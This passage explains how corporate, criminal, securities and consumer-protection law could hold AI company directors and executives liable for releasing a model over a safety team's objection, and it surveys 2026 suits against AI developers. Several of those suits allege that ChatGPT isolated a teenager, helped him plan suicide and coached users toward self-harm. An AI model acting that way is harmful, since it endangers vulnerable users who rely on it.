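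If a company keeps no minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which Wright took to mean documents that convey substantially the same information. Directors who discuss a launch on a messaging app and never write minutes might therefore have to produce the messages. Keeping formal minutes gives directors' private emails better protection.

The amendments also let a company insist that everything it produces counts as part of any later complaint, so the judge can read the whole document and not just the plaintiff's quotations. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) says this should be particularly useful for getting oversight suits dismissed. If a stockholder quoted the safety team's memo, for example, the company could point the judge to the research team's reply in the same board papers.

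The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 law against a constitutional challenge on February 27, 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*). The challengers had attacked other parts of the law, mainly its protection for deals in which directors or controlling stockholders have a conflict, so the ruling offers little guidance on how courts will read the new limits on records.

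A stockholder has other ways to learn about an objection. Testimony from another lawsuit may be public, such as Kolter's account of the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested. An attorney general's complaint may describe internal warnings, though its allegations are also unproven. Directors have their own right under section 220 to examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and they are not limited to the nine categories of records that generally apply to stockholders. A director who suspected that executives were withholding a memo could demand it before the release, which would do more good than a stockholder's demand afterward.

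### Showing that the board cannot judge the claim

The claim in a derivative suit belongs to the corporation, and the board normally decides whether the corporation sues. The plaintiff must therefore either ask the board to sue or explain why asking would be useless, an argument called demand futility. Few plaintiffs ask, because asking concedes that the board can consider the matter fairly, and the business judgment rule then protects a refusal.

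The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a case about Facebook's plan to change its share structure. The court goes through the board one director at a time and asks whether that director

- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct,
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or
- lacks independence from someone who did or does.

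If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half of the directors, the plaintiff can go ahead without asking the board. The court normally looks at the directors in office on the day she files.

Suppose the company in version C has eight directors when the stockholder sues. Five of them read the memo and did nothing, and three joined after the release. She needs only four. If two of the five had resigned and the company had replaced them before she filed, she would have three and would need to show that a newer director was too close to one of the others, perhaps because he worked for another company that the chief executive controlled. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic both changed during 2026, so turnover before a suit could easily matter.

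Courts take directors' personal ties seriously. In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that W. J. Rankin, a director and former chief financial officer, could impartially decide whether to sue Paul Kruse, because Kruse's family had given Rankin his career and had led a campaign that got a building at the local college named after Rankin.

The second question usually decides an oversight claim. Because exculpation normally leaves only claims of bad faith, the plaintiff has to prove much of her case with documents, and against each director separately. She must show which directors received the memo, not just that "the board" did. The best evidence would be a distribution list, an attendance record or a log from the board's document system showing which directors opened it. The log may fall outside the nine kinds of records, but a list of recipients on the front of the board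 papers would not.

### Pleading bad faith

The plaintiff must state specific facts in the complaint before having any right to take testimony or search the company's files. A complaint over version C should give the memo's date, author and recipients, the threshold the model crossed, and what the directors said or failed to say at their next meeting. If the plaintiff alleges only that safety staff "raised concerns", a judge cannot tell whether the directors ignored a specific danger or listened to an ordinary disagreement. The complaint should also name any law the release broke.

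The well-known cases make a stockholder's chances look better than they are. Since 2019 Delaware courts have let oversight claims proceed against directors of Blue Bell, Clovis, AmerisourceBergen (twice), Boeing, Regions and eXp. They have dismissed claims against directors of Marriott, SolarWinds and McDonald's and, in 2026, against Boeing's directors. Seven of these eleven claims survived dismissal, but lawyers mostly write about the claims that survive because survival is unusual. A proper success rate would also count little-noticed routine dismissals and suits that plaintiffs dropped after reading the company's records, and it would almost certainly be far below seven in eleven.

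The successes also depended on documents. AmerisourceBergen stockholders, for instance, won a court order for board-level documents on opioid investigations before they sued the directors, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. If the 2025 amendments keep such documents from future plaintiffs, fewer claims may survive, even though the standard for bad faith has not changed.

### From dismissal to trial

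If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, the plaintiff can demand emails and messages and question witnesses under oath. The memo in version A would most likely come out at this stage, along with whatever the executives wrote to each other about it. The plaintiff could also ask the head of safety whether anyone had told her to soften the objection. Getting past a motion to dismiss is valuable in large part because defendants who expect embarrassing testimony have a reason to settle.

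The board can also try to end the case by appointing a special litigation committee of independent directors, often newly recruited, to investigate the claim and recommend whether to pursue it. If the committee recommends dropping the suit, the court checks whether its members were independent and investigated properly, and may also apply its own judgment about the company's interests. A committee at an AI company would need technical help to evaluate a disputed safety test, and relying on the executives who had overruled the safety team for that help would invite a challenge.

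Most cases that get this far settle, and the court must approve the settlement because the plaintiff is bargaining over the company's claim, not her own. Facebook's directors came unusually close to a judgment. Stockholders accused the directors of letting the company violate a 2012 privacy order and sought about $8 billion. The trial opened in Delaware in July 2025, and the two sides settled for $190 million on its second day, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

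At trial, the plaintiff would have to show that, more likely than not, the directors acted in bad faith and this caused the company's loss. A memo that was enough for a complaint to survive a motion to dismiss might become weaker evidence once the directors explained how they understood it, or stronger evidence if their private messages showed that they had fully understood it.

### Rosen v. Pichai and other AI suits

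Stockholders have begun to bring derivative suits over AI. On November 11, 2026, Phil Rosen sued thirteen directors and officers of Alphabet in federal court in San Jose, California, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 74-page complaint, which accuses the defendants of letting Google build its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recordings of people's voices. Rosen claims that they breached their fiduciary duties, enriched themselves unjustly and misled stockholders in proxy statements, the documents that stockholders receive before they vote. He also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. Alphabet had not responded by late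 November, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

Rosen says he has owned Alphabet stock throughout the relevant period. He does not say how much, and for a Delaware company he does not have to. Ten of the defendants are directors. If they are the whole board, he has to disqualify five of them.

Rosen relies heavily on earlier lawsuits to show that the directors knew of the problem. Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026) lists copyright suits against Google from 2023 and 2024, and a biometric privacy case that, according to the complaint, Google settled for $100 million. Directors would normally hear about large suits against their own company, so these are better evidence of knowledge than the webinar about overdraft fees that the Regions stockholder cited. But a lawsuit is only an accusation, and the directors may have had legal advice that training on copyrighted work was lawful.

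The directors cannot dismiss Rosen's whole case as business risk, because copyright law and the Illinois statute on biometric data are positive law. But his complaint concerns training data and voiceprints, so a ruling on it would not settle what a board must do when its safety staff object to a release.

The same is true of two similar cases. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a suit against Apple's directors and executives over copyrighted training material. An Oklahoma police pension fund has sued Alphabet's directors over a long series of privacy violations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026). None of the three suits challenges a release that a company's safety staff opposed. The public might not learn for months that a stockholder was preparing such a suit, because a records demand is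 a private letter unless it leads to a court case.

A recent suit makes the opposite complaint, that a model came out too late. On October 2, 2026, an investor filed a proposed class action against Alphabet, Pichai and the chief financial officer. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) quotes Pichai's promise in May that the model would arrive the next month. The investor alleges that Alphabet hid "disappointing training results" and a significant delay. Because this is a securities suit rather than a derivative one, any recovery would go to investors who bought shares while the delay was allegedly hidden. A board that delays a model for safety reasons could face a similar suit if executives had kept promising a date they knew was in doubt. It can avoid most of that risk by correcting the promise, without releasing the model.

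### Texas and the three percent rule

Each of these steps depends on where the company is incorporated. A 2025 Texas law, SB 29, lets a publicly traded Texas corporation require plaintiffs in a derivative suit to own a minimum stake, which it can set as high as 3 percent of its stock. According to the law firm Sidley, some unlisted companies with more than 500 shareholders can do the same, and plaintiffs may combine their shares to reach the minimum.

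A federal court enforced the rule in March 2026 against Vladimir Gusinsky, who had sued the directors of Southwest Airlines. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) reports that he owned 100 of the company's roughly 491 million shares. Three percent would be about 14.7 million. The court dismissed the suit because he owned too little stock, regardless of how strong his evidence was.

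The rule does apply to SpaceX, whose AI segment develops the Grok models. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), by law professor Mohsen Manesh, explains that the company's bylaws set the threshold at the full 3 percent. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a plaintiff would need about $37 billion in stock. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* puts the figure at roughly $53 billion, based on a higher share price. Only a few of the largest investment funds could reach either figure, and a group of safety researchers would fall far short.

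Texas has also given directors of public companies stronger legal presumptions, required more detailed complaints and narrowed the right to inspect records, according to The Texas Lawbook. SpaceX sends disputes over directors' duties to the Texas Business Court and requires stockholders to give up a jury trial. If Grok's safety staff objected to a release and the board ignored them, the directors might well have breached their duties, but hardly anyone could bring the claim. SpaceX is a major developer whose AI segment spent $5.1 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its *S-1/A*.

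Manesh suggests that the public offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI will show whether other companies want similar protection. Anthropic has since gone public as a Delaware corporation.

### Directors' duties in the United Kingdom

British law is stricter on directors in principle but makes them hard to sue. Under the Companies Act 2006, a director must promote the success of the company for its members' benefit, while having regard to matters such as its employees, the community and its reputation for high standards of conduct. She must also use the care, skill and diligence expected of a reasonably careful person in her position, and meet a higher standard if she has special expertise. An AI researcher on the board would therefore have to assess a safety memo with the skill expected of an AI researcher.

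A shareholder can bring a derivative claim for negligence alone, and a British company cannot adopt a Delaware-style exculpation clause, because the act makes such clauses void. In version C, a plaintiff could argue that the directors were careless and would not have to prove bad faith.

But she would need the court's permission to continue, and courts are reluctant to give it. In 2023 the High Court in London refused to let the environmental group ClientEarth, which held 27 shares in Shell, pursue a claim that Shell's directors had mishandled climate risk. The judge thought directors were better placed than courts to weigh competing considerations. A losing claimant in Britain also usually has to pay part of the other side's legal costs, which discourages small shareholders.

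These rules would apply to the directors of Google DeepMind's British company, who owe their duties to that company. But outside investors own shares in Alphabet, so they would ordinarily have to sue Alphabet's directors under Delaware law.

### Exculpation, reimbursement and insurance

A director who loses or settles a derivative suit has three possible protections. The first is exculpation, which Delaware companies routinely adopt, according to the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson. A director who carelessly misjudged the memo would therefore usually owe nothing.

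Executives have less protection than directors. Since 2022 Delaware has allowed companies to exculpate certain senior officers, but only in suits that stockholders bring for their own losses, not in derivative suits. A chief executive who was grossly negligent in deciding to release a model could therefore owe the company damages even if the directors who approved the release did not. If the chief executive is also a director, liability may depend on which role he was acting in.

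The second layer is indemnification, meaning reimbursement by the company. When outsiders sue a director, the company can generally pay her legal costs, any settlement and any judgment, so long as she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company. In a derivative suit, the company can pay only her legal costs. If it also paid the settlement, the money would come straight back to it. If a court finds her liable to the company, she needs the court's permission to recover even her legal costs.

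Companies usually pay directors' legal bills as they arrive, in return for each director's promise to repay the money if she turns out not to be entitled to it. A director can therefore defend herself for years without spending much of her own money.

Insurance covers most of the gap. Delaware lets a company buy its directors insurance even against liabilities the company could not reimburse. The relevant part of the policy, called Side A, pays directors directly when the company cannot. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court held, in a case involving the former chief executive of the fruit company Dole, that the state's public policy does not forbid insurance for a director's or officer's fraud.

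Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but typically only after a court has made a final finding of it. This gives both sides a strong reason to settle. In version D, the minutes show directors knowingly approving an illegal release. If they went to trial and lost, the insurer might refuse to pay, and the plaintiff could collect only from the directors' personal assets. If they settled beforehand, the insurer would probably pay. The plaintiff's best evidence therefore makes the case more likely to settle without a public finding of bad faith.

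Whether insurance pays also depends on the type of policy. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Blue Bell's ordinary liability insurers did not have to defend its directors against Marchand's suit, because he sought compensation for the company's losses and those policies covered injuries to people who ate the ice cream. AI companies may also find suitable directors' coverage harder to buy, since the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion in 2025 that would remove all AI-related claims from such coverage.

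### What the settlements paid

Large oversight settlements show how these protections work together:

| Company and subject | Amount | Who paid | Governance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, accounts opened without customers' consent | $240 million | Insurers | Credit for reforms the bank had already made |
| Boeing, 737 MAX crashes | $237.5 million | Insurers | An ombudsperson for safety staff and another director with safety expertise |
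| McKesson, opioid distribution | $175 million | Insurers | Closer board oversight of controlled drugs |
| Blue Bell, listeria | $60 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alphabet, antitrust violations | $500 million over ten years | Alphabet, on its own compliance program | A board committee for risk and compliance |

The settlement Alphabet agreed to in 2025 has the largest figure but brought the company no money. Alphabet promised to spend its own funds on compliance, some of which it might have spent anyway. A new board committee could still help a safety team more than a payment from insurers would, if the committee wants to hear from the team.

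Even the cash settlements cover little of a large loss. Suppose the company in version C loses $5 billion after the release, has 500 million shares, and receives $240 million from the directors' insurers. If the court awards the plaintiff's lawyers 20 percent, the company keeps $192 million, or about 4 percent of what it lost. A plaintiff with 100 shares would gain about $38 through the value of her stock.

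A stockholder has little financial reason to sue, so in practice law firms working for a share of the recovery decide which cases go ahead. They look for a large loss, clear documents and enough insurance to pay a settlement. The directors themselves rarely pay anything. A release that the safety team opposed but that did no visible harm would not interest these firms, however recklessly the board had behaved.

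## Prosecutors, regulators and injured people

SpaceX's 3 percent rule keeps nearly every stockholder from suing its directors, but it does not apply to a prosecutor, a consumer protection agency or a person injured by a Grok model. They need no stock, and they have to show that the company, or a particular person in it, broke a law that protects outsiders, not that anyone was disloyal to the company. US food and drug law makes this unusually easy, because prosecutors can convict an executive who did not know anything was wrong.

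### Executives guilty without knowing

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. A jury convicted him of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, though it could not agree whether the company was guilty. Nobody claimed he had known about the shipments. He received a $1,500 fine and 60 days' probation.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, reasoned that buyers cannot protect themselves from bad drugs, so Congress had put the risk on people who at least had a chance to inform themselves. He held that everyone with a "responsible share" in an illegal shipment was guilty, and left prosecutors, judges and juries to decide who had one. Justice Frank Murphy replied in dissent that guilt is personal.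 He thought it might be proper to hold Dotterweich responsible to his company and its stockholders for negligence, but not to make him a criminal.

Lawyers call this rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Its best-known defendant is John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 stores. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year, inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse. The FDA wrote to him again, but inspectors still found rodents there in March 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

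A majority of the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Park in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. An executive can argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Park could not easily blame his subordinates, because largely the same people handled sanitation in Philadelphia and Baltimore, and the Philadelphia letter had warned him about their work. In a Delaware stockholder suit, the letter would have been a red flag, but Park would probably have won because he had asked about the Baltimore problem and learned that a manager was already fixing it.

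Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, tests of the hens and barns found salmonella more and more often, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. About 56,000 people fell ill that year. Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Prosecutors had agreed that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated.

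The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences two to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). The majority reasoned that the DeCosters were being punished for their own negligence, not for their employees' crimes. Judge Raymond Gruender, in the majority, wrote separately that imprisoning an executive who had not even been negligent would raise serious constitutional concerns. The dissenting judge, Clarence Beam, thought the DeCosters had done almost nothing blameworthy and pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison. But in 1943 another appeals court had upheld a three-month prison sentence for a company president over bad eggs.

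The judge who sentenced the DeCosters held their failure to test the eggs against them, even though no rule required those tests until July 2010. Directors in version C of the hypothetical case argue that no law obliged them to act on the safety team's memo. That defense would be much weaker if selling the dangerous product were itself a crime, as selling contaminated eggs is.

### Fraud at Peanut Corporation and the case against Blue Bell's president

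The misdemeanor carries at most a year in prison. For a felony under the food and drug law, prosecutors usually have to prove intent to defraud or mislead, and intent to deceive the FDA is enough, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025).

Prosecutors won convictions against managers of the Peanut Corporation of America. Salmonella in the company's products caused more than 700 reported illnesses, and health officials estimated that nine people died. Stewart Parnell, the president, and his brother Michael, a food broker, had helped fabricate certificates stating that peanut products were free of salmonella when nobody had tested them or when tests had found it. Stewart was sentenced to 28 years in prison and Michael to 20, according to the Justice Department's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. Mary Wilkerson, who had managed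 quality assurance, got five years for obstructing justice. The brothers lost further appeals in 2025 and stayed in prison, according to Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends* (2025).

Prosecutors fell back on a misdemeanor against Paul Kruse, the former head of Blue Bell, when their evidence of intent did not convince every juror. They had charged him in 2020 with wire fraud and conspiracy, alleging that he had hidden the listeria problem from customers, but the jury could not reach a verdict in August 2022. In March 2023 he agreed to plead guilty to the misdemeanor and pay $100,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the fraud charges (Insurance Journal, 2023). The company had already pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors and paid $17.25 million, according to the Justice Department's *Blue Bell Creameries Ordered To Pay $17.25 Million In Criminal Penalties*.

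There is no such fallback for AI models. An executive who overrules an honest objection and says nothing false about it has not committed fraud, no matter how dangerous the release is. But prosecutors could use the ordinary wire fraud statute to charge an executive who publishes invented test results to win customers, which is close to what the Parnells did.

### Why outside directors are less exposed

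Acme's bylaws gave its chief executive "general and active supervision" of the company, and Park admitted that sanitation was ultimately his responsibility. An outside director attends a few meetings a year, gives no orders to staff and has one vote among many, so she could usually argue that she had no power to clean up a warehouse. She could still be liable, because Frankfurter refused to say which positions carry liability, and her defense weakens as the board takes more direct control of a decision.

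If a doctrine like this covered AI models, the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would be more exposed than most outside directors, because they can halt a release. A head of safety would usually be less exposed than the chief executive who overruled her. Her memo would help show that she had tried to prevent the release but lacked the power to.

The main AI statutes (SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act) have no equivalent. They penalize the developer, but don't make it a crime for an executive to let the company break its safety framework. Legislators could add such a rule in a few words, as Congress did in the Clean Water Act by including "any responsible corporate officer" among the people prosecutors can charge.

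California's attorney general might try to seek penalties from executives without a new law. In *People v. Roscoe* (2008), a state appeals court applied the responsible corporate officer doctrine to civil penalties over a leaking fuel tank. The argument would probably fail under SB 53, because its penalties apply to a "large frontier developer" and not to persons in general.

A new federal crime of this kind looks unlikely for now. A May 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) calls criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses "disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement where an offense requires no guilty state of mind. The order leaves the food and drug statute in force.

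### When an objection makes a public statement misleading

Investors who sue for securities fraud generally have to prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Suppose the company in version C announces on launch day that its safety team found that the model was below the danger threshold. The memo would prove that the statement was false, and a list of the memo's recipients would show who knew. If the company had said only that it takes safety seriously, a court would probably find the statement too vague to support a claim.

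A statement such as "we believe the model is safe to release" is harder to classify, because it is an opinion that executives may sincerely hold. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. But the Court also said that a company that states it believes it is obeying the law does not have to disclose one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved. An AI company could often use the same reasoning to justify omitting one researcher's dissent, but it would find it much harder to justify omitting a formal objection from the team responsible for judging the danger.

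Directors face a stricter rule when their company sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue every director over a misleading registration statement without proving intent to deceive. An outside director then has to show that she made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was accurate. Delaware exculpation does not cover this federal claim, so carelessness alone can make a director liable.

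Anthropic's directors took on that risk with the November 2026 offering. The company's amended filing warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite, according to a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed that month, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. After that warning, investors would struggle to claim they weren't told of the general danger. The warning would protect the directors less if it described something that had already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on that theory, over a software flaw that had exposed Google+ users' data.

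Consumer protection agencies have less to prove. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. It can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. An overruled objection could show that a claim such as "safe for teenagers" had no good basis, or that the company knew of an injury it could have prevented.

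The FTC can pursue individuals who took part in a deceptive practice or had authority to control it. To get money from them, it generally must also show that they knew about the deception or recklessly avoided finding out. In 2023 it finalized an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. The agency alleged that he had known of security problems two years before a breach exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers. He settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Part of the order also applies to him at other companies he runs. Food and drug prosecutors also usually charge the person who ran the company.

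### Injury suits and a director's own liability

People hurt by a model can sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. The safety team's memo would help them show that the company knew of the danger and had a safer option. Even if the memo was wrong in some details, a jury could treat it as evidence that the company was warned.

In one such suit, filed against OpenAI in August 2025, the parents of a California high school student alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and helped him plan his suicide, as Claims Journal's *Google, Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported. The parents also named Sam Altman as a defendant and alleged that he had personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to test GPT-4o before its 2024 launch. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. Even if the parents could prove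 the allegation about testing, they would still have to show that more tests would probably have led OpenAI to fix the behavior that harmed their son.

An objection that reaches senior people can also increase what the company pays. California allows punitive damages for a conscious disregard of other people's safety, but a corporation owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved in the misconduct or approved it. Ignoring a warning could meet that test if the directors had read it, but might not if it had gone no higher than a junior manager.

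Directors can be liable to an injured person for wrongs they personally commit, direct or authorize, but not merely for sitting on the board. The California Supreme Court went somewhat further in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A woman in a Los Angeles condominium complex had installed outdoor lights after a series of crimes, including a burglary of her unit. The directors of the owners' association, who knew about the crimes, ordered her to stop using the lights. An intruder attacked her the first night the lights were off.

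The court let her sue the directors personally. It held that directors can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that a hazard under their control could injure someone and negligently failed to act. They are not liable if a reasonably careful person who knew what they knew might have done the same. The business judgment rule did not protect the directors because it concerns their duties to the corporation, not to people outside it.

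Under that test, the directors in version B would have a good defense, since they questioned both teams and had reasons for going ahead. The directors in version C would be at greater risk of liability than in a stockholder suit, because an injured person would need to prove only negligence, not bad faith. Their exculpation clause would not protect them, though the company could usually reimburse them if they had acted in good faith.

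A court might refuse to extend the 1986 condominium decision to a model release. The condominium directors knew of a danger to one resident and gave the order that put her at risk, whereas a board that approves a model creates a smaller risk for each of millions of strangers. The AI company's directors would also blame the criminal who misused the model, though that argument alone was not enough for the condominium directors.

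### The federal, state and nonprofit actions of 2026

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An agency spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concerned possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

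On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not identify them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A demand for testimony does not accuse the witness of anything, and an FTC official told the New York Post that the agency was not asking the companies to stop or change anything at this stage (杨, *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*). But documents about safeguards could well include internal objections, and investigators could ask executives under oath why they overruled those objections.

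Several states have gone beyond investigating. In April, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation, alongside a civil one, into how OpenAI handles users who threaten to hurt themselves or others (GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*). In June he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot had given information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

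Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14 in courts around the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values. In response to Florida's motion, OpenAI's spokesman said the company wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

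On November 12 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued five developers in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits also sued the OpenAI Foundation, but they did not name any executive or director. They want a court order stopping further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's unfair competition law, which the state's attorney general also used against OpenAI four days later.

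To sue under that law, the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, and the nonprofits may be able to make that argument. Persuading a judge to halt an industry's main line of research would be much harder, especially while Congress and the White House have chosen not to halt it.

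The courts have not yet tested the allegations in these suits. The nonprofits claim that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their models, citing public incidents and warnings from the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance of things going very badly at about 25 percent. Such remarks concern AI in general and do not show that anyone ignored a warning about a particular model. If a suit reaches discovery, the nonprofits could request any written objections from the companies' safety teams, which would be far better evidence.

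## Whether the threat of liability makes releases safer

No AI company's director is known to have paid damages for a release that the safety staff opposed. The threat of liability could still affect releases. Directors who expect to be held liable for ignoring a danger would probably ask more questions and delay more models, and executives who expect those questions would probably prepare better answers. This works only if directors believe they could lose something they care about by ignoring a warning, and if acting on the warning is an easier way to avoid that loss than making sure nobody writes the warning down.

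### How often outside directors pay

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, tried to find every case since 1980 in which outside directors of a public company had paid damages, a settlement or legal fees from their own pockets. Public records rarely show who paid a settlement, so the three law professors searched court decisions and press reports and interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, along with insurers, insurance brokers, pension funds' lawyers and securities regulators. More than once, someone told them about a director who had paid, and another source then revealed that insurance had covered the payment.

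They found thirteen cases by the end of 2005, ten of them over failures of oversight. Investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. Only five derivative suits for damages against outside directors had gone to trial, and the directors paid nothing in any of them.

The sale of Trans Union is one of the thirteen, but even there the directors paid little. Insurance covered $10 million of the $23.5 million settlement. The buyer, which the Pritzker family controlled, covered the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Jerome Van Gorkom made the donation for several directors who would have struggled to afford it.

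In all the other oversight cases, the company was insolvent. An insolvent company cannot reimburse its directors, and the claims against them may exceed their insurance. Twelve directors of WorldCom, a telecommunications company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, paid a total of $24.75 million, and ten directors of the energy company Enron paid $13 million. Black and colleagues describe a "perfect storm" in which the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed the insurance, investors have a strong securities claim, and the people at fault are rich enough to be worth pursuing. An AI company that went bankrupt after a catastrophe could come close to meeting these conditions, especially if it had recently sold shares to the public.

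Later figures are similar. *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) found that outside directors contributed to 13 of 660 settlements, or 2 percent, in suits filed from 2000 to 2005. They contributed to none in suits filed from 2006 to 2010, though 18 percent of those suits were still open. These suits were over misleading statements to investors, so they are only a rough guide to oversight claims. In one exception, six former directors of the bankrupt software company Peregrine Systems settled for $55.95 million, and Mondaq (2009) reported that much of the money would apparently come from personal assets.

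The Facebook privacy case was the first oversight claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Insurance paid the whole settlement, which was about 3 percent of the damages stockholders sought, according to Insurance Journal.

### What a director stands to lose

A rough calculation shows how weak the financial threat can be. Suppose a director in version C, who has read the safety team's memo and done nothing, faces the following risks:

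- a 50 percent chance that the release leads to a suit;
- a 30 percent chance that the suit survives dismissal;
- a 1 percent chance that she then has to pay something beyond her insurance;
- a payment of $20 million if she does.

Her expected cost is:

0.50 × 0.30 × 0.01 × $20,000,000 = $30,000

If releasing the model on time raises the share price by 1 percent and she owns $10 million of stock, she gains $100,000. On these numbers, she is better off ignoring the memo.

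All of these numbers are assumptions, and most of them exaggerate the threat. Few releases carry close to a 50 percent chance of a suit. A payment of $20 million is almost ten times what WorldCom's directors paid on average. The 30 percent figure is closer to the actual rate at which claims survive motions to dismiss. The Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counted 21 trial court rulings on such motions in oversight cases after *Marchand*. Four of the first nine claims survived, but only one of the next twelve did, for a survival rate of 24 percent overall and 8 percent in the later period.

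Some changes to the assumptions reverse the result:

| Change | Expected cost | Gain from releasing on time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Only 8 percent of suits survive dismissal | $8,000 | $100,000 |
| The chance of paying beyond insurance is 5 percent | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| She owns $1 million of stock | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| A suit that survives also costs her $500,000 in time, reputation and lost board seats | $105,000 | $100,000 |

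The threat of liability therefore affects a director with little stock more than a founder with billions of dollars in shares. Harm to a director's reputation can also matter more than the damages she might pay, because reputational harm is far more likely.

The calculation leaves out what happens to the share price if the release goes wrong. If there were also a 50 percent chance of an incident that cut the price by 10 percent, the director would expect to lose $500,000 on her stock. Her shares would then give her a much stronger reason to be careful than her legal duties do, but only about dangers that would hurt the company.

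### Harm that the company never pays for

Derivative suits have the same limitation, because harm to other people counts only if it costs the corporation money. Suppose someone uses a model in an attack that does $10 billion of damage. If nobody can trace the attack to that model, the company may lose nothing, and its stockholders would have no loss to recover. If victims win $1 billion from the company, the directors could owe the company that $1 billion, but not the other $9 billion.

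A catastrophe widens the gap, because a company can't lose more than it owns. For a company worth $100 billion, an accident that does $500 billion of damage is no worse financially than one that does $100 billion.

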